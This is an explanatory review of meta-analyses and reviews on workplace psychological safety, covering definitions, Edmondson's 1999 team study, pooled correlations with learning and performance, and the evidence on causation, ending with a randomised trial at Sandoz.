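# What meta-analyses and reviews show about psychological safety at work

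## What psychological safety means and what the main reviews cover

Psychological safety is the belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks at work, such as admitting an error, asking for help or disagreeing with a manager. These risks are mostly small, but people who ask questions may look incompetent, and reporting a mistake may hurt their chances of promotion. Researchers in management, organisational psychology and healthcare study psychological safety because they expect people who lack it to keep quiet, which would leave their teams without information they need. Most of the research dates from the 1990s onwards. Several reviews now cover it, and a review of those reviews appeared in 2026.

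Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, trace the term to 1965, when the organisational scholars Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis used it in writing about organisational change. Schein and Bennis thought that people would not try new ways of working unless they were in a setting that tolerated failed attempts, without retaliation or guilt.

### Two definitions, and what lies next to them

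In 1990, William Kahn asked when people feel attached to their work and put themselves into it. He counted psychological safety among the necessary conditions and described it as an individual's feeling of being able to show and use one's self "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career".

Most later work uses the definition that Amy Edmondson of Harvard University gave in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a "shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". She treats psychological safety as a property of a team, which exists only if the members see their team in roughly the same way. She had seen teams differ in this respect in an earlier study of hospital teams. A nurse in one team told her matter-of-factly that nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, because the drugs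 were so toxic. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

Both definitions remain in use. In *Annual Perspective*, an overview for healthcare staff, Kingston, Dowell and Mossburg (2022) give Kahn's definition for individuals and Edmondson's for groups. Frazier and colleagues regard the two as complementary views of the same concept, since both concern a workplace where people see little interpersonal risk. That seems fair as a matter of definition, but it leaves open whether a finding about individuals also holds for teams.

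Psychological safety resembles trust, which organisational researchers usually define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else may do. Edmondson distinguished the two in a later essay, summarised by Frazier and colleagues. A person who trusts a colleague gives that colleague the benefit of the doubt, while a person who feels psychologically safe expects to receive it. *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, a plain-language guide from the State of Michigan, gives a different distinction, also based on Edmondson. Trust usually concerns two parties, whereas most people on a team tend to share one view of how safe the team is.

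Psychological safety is easier to separate from related concepts by definition than in data. Edmondson conceded in 1999 that her survey items overlapped in meaning with other interpersonal concepts, "especially trust", and that her results could not conclusively separate psychological safety from them. She distinguished it more firmly from cohesiveness, because being close-knit can make a group's members less willing to disagree, as in groupthink. She also did not mean permissiveness or constant good cheer.

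Work engagement is easier to distinguish from psychological safety. It is the degree to which people invest physical, mental and emotional energy in their own work, whereas psychological safety concerns their surroundings, particularly how other people will react if they take a risk. Kahn thought that safety makes engagement possible. If he was right, the two should rise and fall together without being the same thing, and researchers can then test whether measuring safety helps predict performance once engagement is known.

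### Edmondson's questionnaire and her model

To measure the belief, Edmondson wrote seven statements and asked team members to rate each on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The statements cover, among other things, whether teammates hold mistakes against the person who made them, whether members can raise problems and difficult issues, and whether it is hard to ask others on the team for help. She worded three of the seven negatively, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. This guards against people who tick the same box for every statement.

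She gave the survey to teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams ranged from sales and production teams to product development teams, and 427 people in 51 teams answered. She also surveyed managers outside each team who received its work, and 135 of them rated how well the team learned and performed.

Before comparing teams, she had to show that psychological safety was a characteristic of teams. She calculated an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams rather than within them. It was 0.39 for psychological safety, compared with 0.03 for internal motivation, which ought to vary from person to person. Teammates tended to agree about how safe their team was, though far from perfectly.

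In her model, safety benefits customers only indirectly, by making people willing to engage in learning behaviour: seeking feedback, sharing information, asking for help, talking about errors and experimenting. These activities improve performance because they let a team notice what is going wrong and change it.

The evidence for the first step is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they follow a rising straight line exactly, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. The correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour was 0.80 when team members rated both, and 0.60 when the outside managers rated learning. The second figure deserves more attention because members who simply like their team may rate it highly on everything,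 which could inflate the first figure but not the second.

For the whole path she used a three-stage test:

1. Learning behaviour, as members rated it, predicted performance as the outside managers rated it.
2. Psychological safety predicted learning behaviour.
3. When she entered safety and learning behaviour into one equation for performance, the coefficient for safety fell to 0.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while that for learning behaviour was 0.60 and remained significant.

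This is the pattern one would expect if psychological safety improves performance through learning. It is not strong evidence that safety affects performance only through learning, because a modest direct effect could easily go undetected with 51 teams. Edmondson called the sample small for this kind of analysis and cautioned against generalising from one company.

She also examined what might produce psychological safety. Support from the wider organisation (information, resources and rewards) clearly predicted it, while coaching by the team leader fell just short of statistical significance in the same equation. She called these results tentative because all the measures came from the same survey.

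The study was cross-sectional, measuring everything at one point in time, so Edmondson wrote that she could not demonstrate cause. She thought influence probably runs both ways, since a team feels safer after someone takes a risk and nobody punishes it. She also expected limits, because a team on a machine-paced assembly line has little to gain from experimenting, while a team designing a new product has a great deal to gain.

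### Three narrative reviews

Reviewers can summarise this research with a meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of many earlier studies into average effects, as Frazier and colleagues did with 136 samples. They can also write a narrative review, which summarises the studies in words. Readers can learn from a narrative review what researchers have examined, which explanations they favour and where the gaps are, but not how large a relationship is on average.

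The other three broad reviews of the workplace research are narrative. *An Umbrella Review of Relational Enablers of Psychological Safety and Identity-Related Gaps* (Gonzalez, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of each, so readers can compare them on the same terms.

Edmondson and Lei (2014) review work from the 1990s to 2012 in *Psychological Safety*. They do not report how many studies they include, but they sort them by whether they concern individuals, groups or organisations. A study of individuals might relate an employee's sense of safety to their willingness to speak up. Studies of groups compare teams, as Edmondson's own did, and studies of organisations compare firms.

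Studies at these levels give psychological safety different roles, and Gonzalez and colleagues list four from the 2014 review. It can be an antecedent, assumed to come before a result such as learning, or an outcome of something else, such as leadership. It can be a mediator, the link through which one thing affects another, as in the part of Edmondson's model that runs from coaching to learning. It can also be a moderator, a condition that makes another relationship stronger or weaker. This makes findings hard to combine, since two studies of "the effect of psychological safety" may be testing quite different claims.

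Edmondson and Lei nonetheless concluded that, across decades and levels, psychological safety "facilitates the willing contribution of ideas and actions to a shared enterprise". They considered it critical for understanding voice (speaking up with concerns or suggestions), teamwork, and learning in teams and organisations. The factors they said seem to foster it include open and inclusive managers, good relationships between colleagues, supportive team structures and, in healthcare, the status that comes with a person's role.

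Newman, Donohue and Eva (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, covered much of the same material more systematically. Gonzalez and colleagues count 83 studies in the review. (Some web pages give 62, but that is the count for a different review, of healthcare workers.) The search and selection of studies were systematic, but the review is a narrative synthesis and pools no effect sizes. Some web pages wrongly credit it with meta-analytic correlations, probably through confusion with the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, which came out in the same year under the same main title.

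Newman and colleagues found that supportive leadership repeatedly appears among the antecedents of psychological safety, whether it is called inclusive, ethical, transformational or shared leadership. Other recurring antecedents are familiarity among team members, good relations with co-workers and supportive organisational practices. Researchers very often treat psychological safety as the mediator between factors like these and some result at work.

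Newman and colleagues' main complaint was that researchers had shown many times that leadership and safety go together without explaining well how safety develops. They wanted researchers to use several theories to explain this. One candidate is conservation of resources theory, which Dieckmann and colleagues (2022) applied to a hospital emergency department in *Psychological safety during the test of new work processes*. According to this theory, people try to acquire and protect the things they value, and losing them is stressful. A supportive boss or helpful colleagues count as resources, and an employee who has plenty of them can better bear the risk of speaking up. The proposal is testable, since it implies that the same risk should feel worse to someone whose resources are running low.

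The literature had grown a good deal by the third review, *Psychological Safety Comes of Age* (Edmondson and Bransby, 2023), which covered 185 studies. Edmondson and Bransby read the studies for themes and also ran a co-word analysis, which identifies clusters of research by counting which terms tend to occur together across papers. Neither method measures the strength of an effect.

Edmondson and Bransby found four themes. The first, "getting things done", concerns performance. The second, "learning behaviours", continues the line of research from 1999. The third, improving the work experience, concerns the value of psychological safety to employees themselves, a return to Kahn's interests. The fourth is leadership, where the studies look at whether leaders listen, are open about what they know, tolerate errors and share feedback they have received. Edmondson and Bransby concluded that psychological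 safety is important in helping organisations learn and perform in changing environments, and that the pandemic had made it more relevant.

### What changed between 2014 and 2023

Edmondson and Lei's review called for longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, as well as a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods and research across cultures. Three years later, the review by Newman and colleagues still listed longitudinal and cross-cultural research among the gaps. It also criticized the reliance on questionnaires, which *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* acknowledges as a limitation of its own survey of management teams. *A question of time*, a study of how diversity affects safety as teams develop, also says that most existing research captures a single moment, but adds that researchers have begun to turn their attention to how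 safety changes.

Part of the change by 2023 was in how the reviews were organised. The 2014 review grouped studies by level, which suited a field still working out whether psychological safety belonged to individuals, teams or organisations. The 2023 review grouped them by what researchers were trying to explain, and its subtitle describes the literature as "established". According to Gonzalez and colleagues, all three reviews acknowledged limits to do with culture, but only the 2023 one raised race or ethnicity.

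The conclusions also became somewhat firmer. The 2014 review described psychological safety as a critical factor in understanding learning and teamwork, while the 2023 review made the causal claim that it helps to enable learning and performance. More studies do not by themselves justify a causal claim, particularly if many of them share the cross-sectional design that Edmondson warned about in 1999. None of the three reviews formally appraised the quality of the studies it included.

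### The 2026 review of reviews

Gonzalez and colleagues conducted an umbrella review, which treats each existing review as a single item, to find which interpersonal factors foster psychological safety. They searched five databases and Google Scholar in July 2025, screened 1,638 records after removing duplicates, and kept 11 reviews that dealt with what leads to psychological safety at work. Seven came from healthcare. The other four were the three narrative reviews above and the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues.

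They sorted the factors into leadership, team dynamics, relations between people (such as trust and open communication) and individual capacities (such as experience or emotional intelligence). Leadership was the most familiar of these. The list includes factors that reviews have named, but does not rank them by strength. It even includes laissez-faire (hands-off) leadership, as well as leaders who coach and actively invite opinions. The 11 reviews also can't be counted as 11 independent confirmations, because reviews of the same literature can draw on the same studies.

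Only one of the 11 reviews, by Frazier and colleagues, was a meta-analysis, so any average effect size in this set comes from it. Five reviews, all in healthcare, appraised the quality of their studies and mostly rated it fair to good, with "fair" more common. Gonzalez and colleagues also checked whether the reviews had assessed publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. They judged the question inapplicable to seven reviews because of their type and found no such assessment in the other four, including the meta-analysis.

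## How strongly psychological safety goes with learning, performance and attitudes

Frazier and colleagues searched four databases for the phrase "psychological safety" and for articles that cited Edmondson's 1999 study. They also searched nine journals by hand, checked dissertations, conference programmes and reference lists, and asked members of two professional societies for unpublished work. They found 457 candidates. To be included, a study had to report new data, give a sample size and a correlation (or a statistic they could convert into one), and measure psychological safety in the sense of interpersonal risk. The last condition excluded studies that used the phrase to mean attitudes to accidents and injuries.

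That left 117 studies with 136 independent samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. A third of the studies were dissertations, conference papers or working papers, which somewhat reduces the bias from journals' preference for positive results.

Two researchers coded each study separately and agreed on 91% of the codes. The categories were broad, so trust in a leader and transformational leadership, for example, both counted as "positive leader relations". When a sample had several correlations for the same category, the researchers merged them so that no sample counted twice in an average. They then weighted each sample by its size.

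The table shows the results for individual employees. r is the average observed correlation, and ρ (rho) is the corrected correlation, which estimates what r would be if both measures were free of random error. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average ρ.

| Outcome | Samples | r | ρ | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 15 | .48 | .62 | .51 to .73 |
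| Satisfaction | 20 | .42 | .53 | .46 to .60 |
| Information sharing | 19 | .42 | .52 | .40 to .63 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 18 | .39 | .48 | .38 to .57 |
| Engagement | 13 | .36 | .45 | .34 to .56 |
| Task performance | 18 | .35 | .43 | .31 to .56 |
| Voice (speaking up) | 8 | .27 | .31 | .26 to .35 |
| Creativity | 10 | .11 | .13 | .06 to .21 |

Psychological safety correlates most strongly with learning, as Edmondson's model predicts. Some of that correlation may come from the questionnaires, since asking for help is part of both Edmondson's safety scale and her concept of learning behaviour. The correlation with voice, or speaking up, is only half as large as the one with learning. This is surprising, because speaking up is almost by definition the kind of risk that psychological safety concerns. Creativity is barely related to safety.

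### What the correction does

Random error in a questionnaire blurs the differences between people, and this weakens any correlation with something else. Researchers describe the amount of error with a reliability, a number from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

ρ = r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

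For task performance, the correlation rises from .35 to .43 if it is divided by about .81. That is the divisor when both measures have a reliability of .81, an ordinary value for this field. According to Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, a web summary of work by Liu and colleagues on 238 samples, psychological safety questionnaires have average reliabilities between .77 and .81.

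Those figures are Cronbach's alphas. Frazier and colleagues also used alpha, filling in an average for studies that did not report one. Alpha measures how consistently a person answers similar questions. It does not detect the effects of a bad mood on the day of the survey or a tendency to rate everything generously, so a correlation "corrected for unreliability" still includes those effects.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Psychological safety and task performance share 12% of their variance before correction and 18% after, so on either figure more than four-fifths of the variance in performance is not linearly related to psychological safety. The corrected figure is better for theory because it describes the relation between safety and performance themselves. A manager who hands out a questionnaire will probably find a relation closer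 to the uncorrected figure.

### Leadership, work design and personality

Frazier and colleagues pooled studies of the factors assumed to lead to psychological safety in the same way. Good relations with a leader had a corrected correlation of .44 with psychological safety, across 30 samples. The estimates varied little with the theory of leadership a study used, from .36 for inclusive leadership to .42 for transformational leadership, meaning leadership that inspires people towards a shared goal. These styles may all foster safety about equally, or the questionnaires may mostly measure whether people like their boss.

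Psychological safety correlated at .49 with support from colleagues and the organisation, and at .62 with support from peers alone. It also correlated with knowing clearly what one's role involves (.63) and with having autonomy (.47). Correlations with personality traits were weaker. The corrected correlation was .35 for proactivity (a tendency to take the initiative in changing things), .24 for keenness to learn and .17 for emotional stability. Openness to experience had no detectable relation to safety, although the researchers had predicted one.

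*A Meta-Analytic Literature Review on Organization-Level Drivers of Team Learning* (2020), which covers 4,778 teams, found that organisational culture and job resources correlate robustly with team states such as psychological safety and cohesion.

The largest correlation in the analysis is .86, for interdependence, meaning how far people rely on each other to get their work done. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a feature of the job and a belief about how colleagues will react share 74% of their variance. The raw correlation was already high at .62, and the correction raised it by more than a third. The estimate comes from only five samples, whose results varied widely, and the interval runs from .64 to 1.00, the highest possible correlation. The corresponding figure for teams is .40. Frazier and colleagues suggest that safety is more likely to develop where employees must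 rely on each other. That may well be true, but the .86 is a poor guide to how much anyone would gain by redesigning jobs.

### An average that fits neither group of countries

The interval for task performance, .31 to .56, is for the average, and individual studies can lie far outside it. Frazier and colleagues calculated that, for task performance, sampling error would produce about 7% of the variation between samples. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 75% suggests heterogeneity, meaning that the relationship itself differs from one setting to another. All of their broad categories fell below 75%.

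One possible explanation was national culture, specifically uncertainty avoidance, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how far members of a society feel threatened by uncertain and ambiguous situations. Frazier and colleagues split countries into high and low groups at the median score on this measure. Belgium, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico and Spain were in the high group, while the low group included the United States, Canada, Australia, China, the Netherlands and Sweden.

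The raw correlation between psychological safety and task performance was .65 in four samples from high-avoidance countries and .22 in thirteen samples from low-avoidance countries. The overall average of .35 is the mean of these two correlations, weighted by the number of people in each group, so it doesn't describe either group. Safety and performance shared 42% of their variance in the high-avoidance samples and 5% in the low-avoidance samples.

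The gap was similar for engagement, with corrected correlations of .58 in high-avoidance countries and .28 in low-avoidance ones, and smaller for learning (.77 and .60). There was almost no difference for citizenship behaviour, meaning helpful acts outside one's job description. Leadership was more strongly correlated with safety in low-avoidance countries.

Frazier and colleagues think that psychological safety may matter more where taking risks is not the norm, since people there hold back unless something reassures them. That is plausible, but four samples are weak evidence for it. Results also varied widely across the four, and the comparison does not adjust for other ways they may have differed from the other thirteen, such as the kind of work or who rated performance. It does show that .35 is a bad forecast for a new study in, say, the United States.

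### Whether safety adds anything to engagement

Kahn thought psychological safety works by making engagement possible. If he was right, an employer who already measures engagement might learn little more about performance from a safety survey. A measure's incremental validity is how much it improves a prediction already based on another measure.

Frazier and colleagues tested it by predicting task performance from engagement alone, then from engagement and safety together, and measuring the rise in R², the share of variance in performance that the predictors account for. They took the correlations involving safety from their own pooled data and the one between engagement and performance (r = .36) from an earlier meta-analysis, so no single group of employees supplied all the numbers. *The Link between Work Engagement and Job Performance* (2023) later pooled 166 samples and found nearly the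 same correlation between engagement and performance, .37.

They reported that safety and engagement together accounted for 41% of the variance in performance, with safety adding 13 percentage points beyond engagement and engagement adding 10 beyond safety. Safety alone would therefore account for 31%, which implies a correlation with performance of about .55, but their main results put it at .43.

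The most likely explanation is a heavier correction for unreliability, rather than a mistake. Frazier and colleagues wrote only that they re-corrected the raw correlations using "equal estimates" of reliability, but their numbers fit a reliability of about .52 for performance. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) found that same average for supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. It is an interrater reliability, which measures how well two supervisors agree about the same employee. Two supervisors' ratings agree much less than one supervisor's answers to similar questions do. With reliabilities of .52 for performance and .78 for safety, the raw correlation of .35 becomes .55.

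So how much does the reported .13 depend on this choice? If a is the correlation of safety with performance, b that of engagement with performance, and c that between safety and engagement, then

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

and the contribution of safety is R² − b². With the raw correlations (.35, .36 and .36), R² is .185 and engagement alone gives .130, so safety adds a little under .06. Frazier and colleagues did not publish this calculation, nor those in the last three rows of the next table.

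| Correction | a | b | c | Added by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, performance reliability apparently .52 | .55 | .53 | .43 | .13 |
| Performance reliability .65 | .49 | .47 | .43 | .10 |
| Lighter correction, as in the main results | .43 | .44 | .45 | .07 |
| None | .35 | .36 | .36 | .06 |

The .65 in the second row comes from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024). That paper also advises against using one overall average for such corrections, because supervisors agree less about managers (.57) than about other staff (.68). Putting the .43 from the main results into the formula beside engagement's .53 gives .05, but it would be wrong to do this because it corrects one predictor lightly and the other heavily.

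The heavy correction makes sense when supervisors rate performance, but less so for self-ratings or objective results, where disagreement between supervisors isn't the source of error. The pooled studies included objective measures. Safety still adds something in every row, but "between 6% and 13% of the variance" is fairer than "13%".

The results also vary with culture. In the low-avoidance countries, the raw correlations of safety with performance and engagement were only .22 and .21. If engagement predicts performance as well there as it does elsewhere, safety adds about .02.

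The same correction affects the comparisons with leadership. Frazier and colleagues reported that safety adds .23 to the prediction of performance from transformational leadership, but the raw correlations give .09. Frazier and colleagues also concluded that safety adds more to the prediction of task performance than of citizenship behaviour, where it added .06 beyond engagement. Safety does correlate somewhat more with task performance, but the heavy correction exaggerates the difference.

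### Work that demands learning

Results may also vary between studies because the kind of work differs, as Edmondson suspected when she contrasted assembly lines with product design. But of 20 papers that predicted a link between psychological safety and team learning, 17 treated that link as the same in every setting.

Sanner and Bunderson (2015), in *When feeling safe isn't enough*, argued that safety should matter most in knowledge-intensive work, and tested this with a meta-analysis of teams. They defined such work as complex, calling for creativity, or requiring "sensemaking" (working out what an unclear situation means). According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, they found 51 usable studies covering 3,687 teams, most of them made up of working professionals. Two research assistants matched the jobs in the workplace studies to entries in two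 American occupational databases and took scores for the three characteristics from there. This is a sensible way to keep the researchers' expectations out of the scoring, but the scores describe a typical job of that kind, and a particular team's work may have been quite different.

On average, the corrected correlation was .58 between safety and learning and .32 between safety and performance. Sanner and Bunderson then split the studies at the median for all occupations:

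| Type of work | Safety and learning (ρ) | Safety and performance (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | .64 to .66 | .36 to .40 |
| Below the median | .34 to .39 | .15 to .27 |

Each range covers the results for the three characteristics. The confidence intervals of the upper and lower groups did not overlap for learning, but for performance they did when the split was by sensemaking. In regressions, complexity accounted for 34% of the variation in correlations between studies for learning and 47% for performance. These regressions used 27 and 22 studies, however, and Sanner and Bunderson had to test each characteristic on its own, so they could not separate the influence of complexity from that of creativity.

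Researchers have also mostly studied the kind of work where the link between safety and learning is strong. Of the 27 field studies of that link, 81% concerned jobs above the median for creativity and 78% concerned jobs above the median for complexity. Sanner and Bunderson inferred that the published averages are higher than the average for the whole workforce would be. If they are right, other pooled averages are also higher, to the extent that they draw on similar workplaces.

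Sanner and Bunderson suggest that safety removes an obstacle to learning but doesn't supply a reason to learn, so it may not be enough where the task doesn't require learning. The data would look the same if task demands drove learning and safety only helped or hindered it. Complex jobs may also attract or select people who like to learn, which Sanner and Bunderson did not code for. In less demanding work, the corrected correlation is weaker but still far from zero, at .34 to .39.

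### From safety through learning to performance

In the largest of these meta-analyses, *There is No End to Learning, but How Does it Begin?*, Marlow and Lacerenza (2025) pooled 198 samples with 15,536 teams to find out what goes with team learning. The category most strongly related to learning was shared motivation, such as a team's confidence in its own abilities. Next came feelings about the team, where they placed psychological safety, and then cognitive states, where they placed trust. Within those categories, psychological safety and confidence were the strongest single factors, according to the Journal of Management Studies' plain-language account of the research, *The Power of Team Learning*.

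Marlow and Lacerenza then tested a model on a second set of 53 samples, with 4,468 teams. In their model, a team that is keen to develop its skills comes to feel safe, safety makes it more ready to learn, and learning improves performance and innovation. This is Edmondson's model with a step added before safety and innovation added as an outcome. Edmondson tested hers on 51 teams, so the new evidence is far more precise. Marlow and Lacerenza concluded that the data support their model, and the plain-language account describes each step as cause and effect.

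Pooled correlations cannot establish that order, however many teams they cover, because a correlation has no direction. In a path model, researchers choose an order and then estimate how strong each link would be if that order were right.

Sanner and Bunderson's average correlations can't show whether safety improves performance through learning. They found .58 between safety and learning and .39 between learning and performance. If safety affected performance only through learning, the correlation between safety and performance would be the product of the two, about .23. It would also be .23 if the order were reversed, so that teams that perform well have more time to discuss their mistakes, and their members feel safer after finding that nobody gets punished for doing so. The same is true if learning produces both safety and good performance.

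The observed correlation was .32, which doesn't exactly match any of the three simple explanations. A direct link between safety and performance could explain the difference, and so could good management that raises both. The difference might also be an artefact of averaging, because the three correlations came from sets of studies that only partly overlapped (33, 11 and 29 studies), and the teams in one set may not resemble those in another.

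## Whether psychological safety causes these outcomes

Psychological safety correlates at .43 with task performance, but this correlation could arise even if safety is not one of the causes of performance. In that case, a manager's efforts to raise safety would not improve performance.

Performance may affect psychological safety, which researchers call reverse causation. A sales team that has just beaten its target has little to fear from its manager, while people on a team that keeps missing its targets may start hiding their mistakes.

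Confounding occurs when a third factor raises both psychological safety and performance. Good management is the obvious candidate, because a competent manager may put people at ease and organise their work well. If management quality correlated at .60 with both safety and performance, safety and performance would correlate at .36 (.60 × .60) even if neither affected the other. That is roughly the raw correlation of .35 that Frazier and colleagues found.

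Same-source bias can arise when one person reports on both things, because a good mood may colour both answers.

The aspects of management that researchers have measured explain less of the correlation than one might expect. If a is the correlation of safety with performance, m that of safety with a third factor, and n that of the third factor with performance, then the correlation that remains when the third factor is held constant is

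(a − mn) / √((1 − m²)(1 − n²))

In the figures that Frazier and colleagues compiled, transformational leadership has raw correlations of .38 with psychological safety and .19 with performance. Holding leadership constant lowers the correlation between safety and performance only from .35 to .31. Holding peer support constant instead (raw correlations of .50 and .20) lowers it to .29. Frazier and colleagues did not publish these adjusted correlations, which are calculated from their figures. The adjustments do not rule out confounding, since a questionnaire about a leader measures only part of what makes a workplace well run.

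### Who answered, and when

Frazier and colleagues recorded how each study had collected its data. Only 13% of the correlations were between variables measured from different sources, as when employees report how safe they feel and a supervisor rates their performance. For 35% of the correlations, researchers had measured the two variables at different times.

Correlations were 27% higher when one person reported both variables at the same time than when the variables came from different sources at different times. A correlation of .50 in the first case would therefore be about .39 in the second. The correlations from different sources and times were still moderate and statistically significant, so same-source bias probably inflates the averages but can't fully explain them.

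The source of the ratings mattered most for leadership. Its corrected correlation with safety was .45 when the same person rated both and .29 when different people did. For teams, the figures were .44 and .15. But Frazier and colleagues point out that a second source is not always better. If employees feel safe because of how they see their leader, their own view is the relevant one, and somebody else's rating may make the relationship look weaker than it is.

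Separating the measurements in time has a similar drawback if safety itself changes quickly. If people's sense of safety in March poorly predicts how safe they feel in May, it will also poorly predict their performance in May, even if safety does affect performance. Of the 217 studies reviewed by Liu and colleagues (2024), only six reported the correlation between people's safety scores on different occasions. These correlations ranged from .27 to .98, with an average of .66. Some of the 27% may therefore reflect real change in safety rather than bias. All 217 studies measured safety by self-report, which is hard to avoid with a belief and need not cause same-source bias if somebody else supplies the other measure.

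Neither precaution rules out confounding. Good management, for example, could lead an employee to report feeling safe in March and to impress a supervisor in May, even if feeling safe had no effect on the employee's performance.

### Objective measures and unpublished studies

Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety had a corrected correlation of .40 with subjective measures of individual task performance, such as a supervisor's rating, but only .07 with objective measures. At .07, safety and performance share about half a percent of their variance. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence in the meta-analysis against the claim that safety improves performance, because it suggests that safety goes with looking good to others rather than with doing better work.

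Frazier and colleagues also tested the difference in a regression that controlled for source, timing, publication and whether the participants were students. According to the coding printed beneath the results, objective measures gave correlations .19 higher, which contradicts the simple averages. The coding note may be wrong, since the other significant coefficients agree with those averages.

The objective studies may also have been unusual in other respects. Frazier and colleagues give course performance as their example of an objective measure, which suggests that some of the participants were students, and the correlation with task performance tended to be lower among students and in unpublished studies. The comparison required only three studies of each kind, so a few unpublished student projects could have produced much of the gap. For teams, there was no detectable difference between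 objective and subjective measures.

Published and unpublished studies differ more clearly. The corrected correlation with individual task performance was .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones. For citizenship behaviour, the figures were .35 and .26. The difference for learning was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Publication bias may explain the gap, but the unpublished studies may also be weaker, with noisier measures. Either way, the overall task performance correlation of .43 depends on how many unpublished studies Frazier and colleagues found, and it is probably too high if they missed many.

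Study design made no significant difference in 24 of the 33 comparisons for individuals and 14 of the 16 for teams. Frazier and colleagues could test timing in 12 relationships, and it mattered in only one. Safety correlated at .54 with job satisfaction measured at the same time and at .25 with satisfaction measured at another time. The null results are somewhat reassuring, but many of the comparisons involved few studies and could easily have missed a real difference.

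### Confident conclusions from weak designs

Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024) graded 89 quantitative studies in *Psychological safety: An evidence review*, written for the CIPD, a professional body for human resources. The grades ran from AA, for reviews that pool randomised trials, to D, for cross-sectional studies. A study could also lose marks for weaknesses such as a small sample.

Most of the 89 studies got a D, and only eight got a B or better. One of the eight was the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues. Its grade seems too high, because meta-analyses of cross-sectional studies get a C under the scheme, and about two-thirds of its correlations came from measurements taken at a single time.

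Capezio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the studies "clearly demonstrate" a "large, positive" link between psychological safety and many different outcomes at work. They also wrote that leaders' style and skills directly enhance or undermine psychological safety. But among the limitations, they say that they cannot confirm a causal relationship and that nobody should present the findings as conclusive.

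The statement about outcomes is compatible with those limits, since a relationship need not be causal, but the statement about leaders conflicts with them because it implies that leaders' behaviour changes how safe people feel. Elsewhere in the review, Capezio and colleagues are more careful, noting that some of the "outcomes" in their table, such as helping behaviour and team cohesion, may come before safety rather than after it.

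"Large" is also too strong for some of the outcomes. Capezio and colleagues say that meta-analyses show correlations above .5 with work engagement, among other outcomes. But the meta-analytic figure for engagement in their table is .45, and the only figure above .5 comes from a study they graded D.

They found no quantitative study of the effect of a programme designed to raise psychological safety. They cited an earlier review of such programmes in healthcare, where some seemed to help and others didn't.

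### Evidence over several years

Researchers can learn more about the order of events by following the same organisations over time. In *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?*, Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) followed 545 public schools in New York City over three years, using more than 170,000 teacher survey responses. They also measured felt accountability, roughly how far people feel answerable for their work.

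In a study by Higgins and colleagues, psychological safety on its own did not help schools perform better over time. Performance was measured by whether a school made "Adequate Yearly Progress", a federal target based on test scores. Schools did best with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability, which the researchers had not expected. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, safety on its own was negatively related to performance.

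Teachers' moods can't directly inflate a measure like this, which is an advantage over most of the studies in the meta-analysis. But a pass-or-fail target is crude, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that this one is controversial. Pupils' test scores are also only distantly related to whether teachers feel able to speak up in a staff meeting. And the study doesn't remove confounding. For instance, schools with low safety and high accountability may have had strict heads who concentrated on test preparation.

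Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) also found that high levels of psychological safety were associated with lower performance in routine work. This goes further than Sanner and Bunderson's finding that the link with performance was weaker, but still positive, in less demanding jobs.

Confounding can hide a benefit of psychological safety as well as create the appearance of one, and length of service may be an example. *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, by Edmondson, Kerrissey and Bransby, examined how psychological safety changes over time, using data on about 10,000 American healthcare workers from 2017 to 2021, according to the CIPD's summary. New hires start out with more psychological safety and then lose some of it, according to *The Field Guide to Psychological Safety*, an online index of research. New hires are also still learning the job, so a survey that mixes them with experienced colleagues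 could make psychological safety look less useful than it is.

### Two trials that raised safety

A randomised trial assigns a programme by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start should be due to luck. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, reverse causation and confounding are no longer plausible explanations for the difference.

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe) reports a trial at Sandoz, then the generic-medicines division of Novartis. *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025) gives a full account. The researchers randomly divided 684 teams into three groups. The main analysis covers the 544 teams, with more than 4,300 employees, that had survey results from before and after the trial.

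Managers in two of the groups received an email in September 2021 about the importance of regular one-to-one meetings, followed by reminders over the next six weeks. Each email came with a one-page guide. Managers given the "Needs" guide were to talk about what mattered most to each person in the long term. Those given the "Tasks" guide were to find out what was getting in the way of the person's work. Managers in the control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

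The researchers measured safety with two statements from the company's own survey, one about feeling safe to share feedback and one about whether the team values different perspectives. On a 100-point scale, the Needs guide raised the score by 1.7 points, or 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The Tasks guide raised it by 0.8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results are too close to show that either guide works better.

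The Needs guide had its largest effect, 4.9 points, among the third of teams that started with the lowest safety. It had no detectable effect in the top third, where scores were already above 90. This comparison was exploratory, but it makes sense that teams with more room to improve would gain more.

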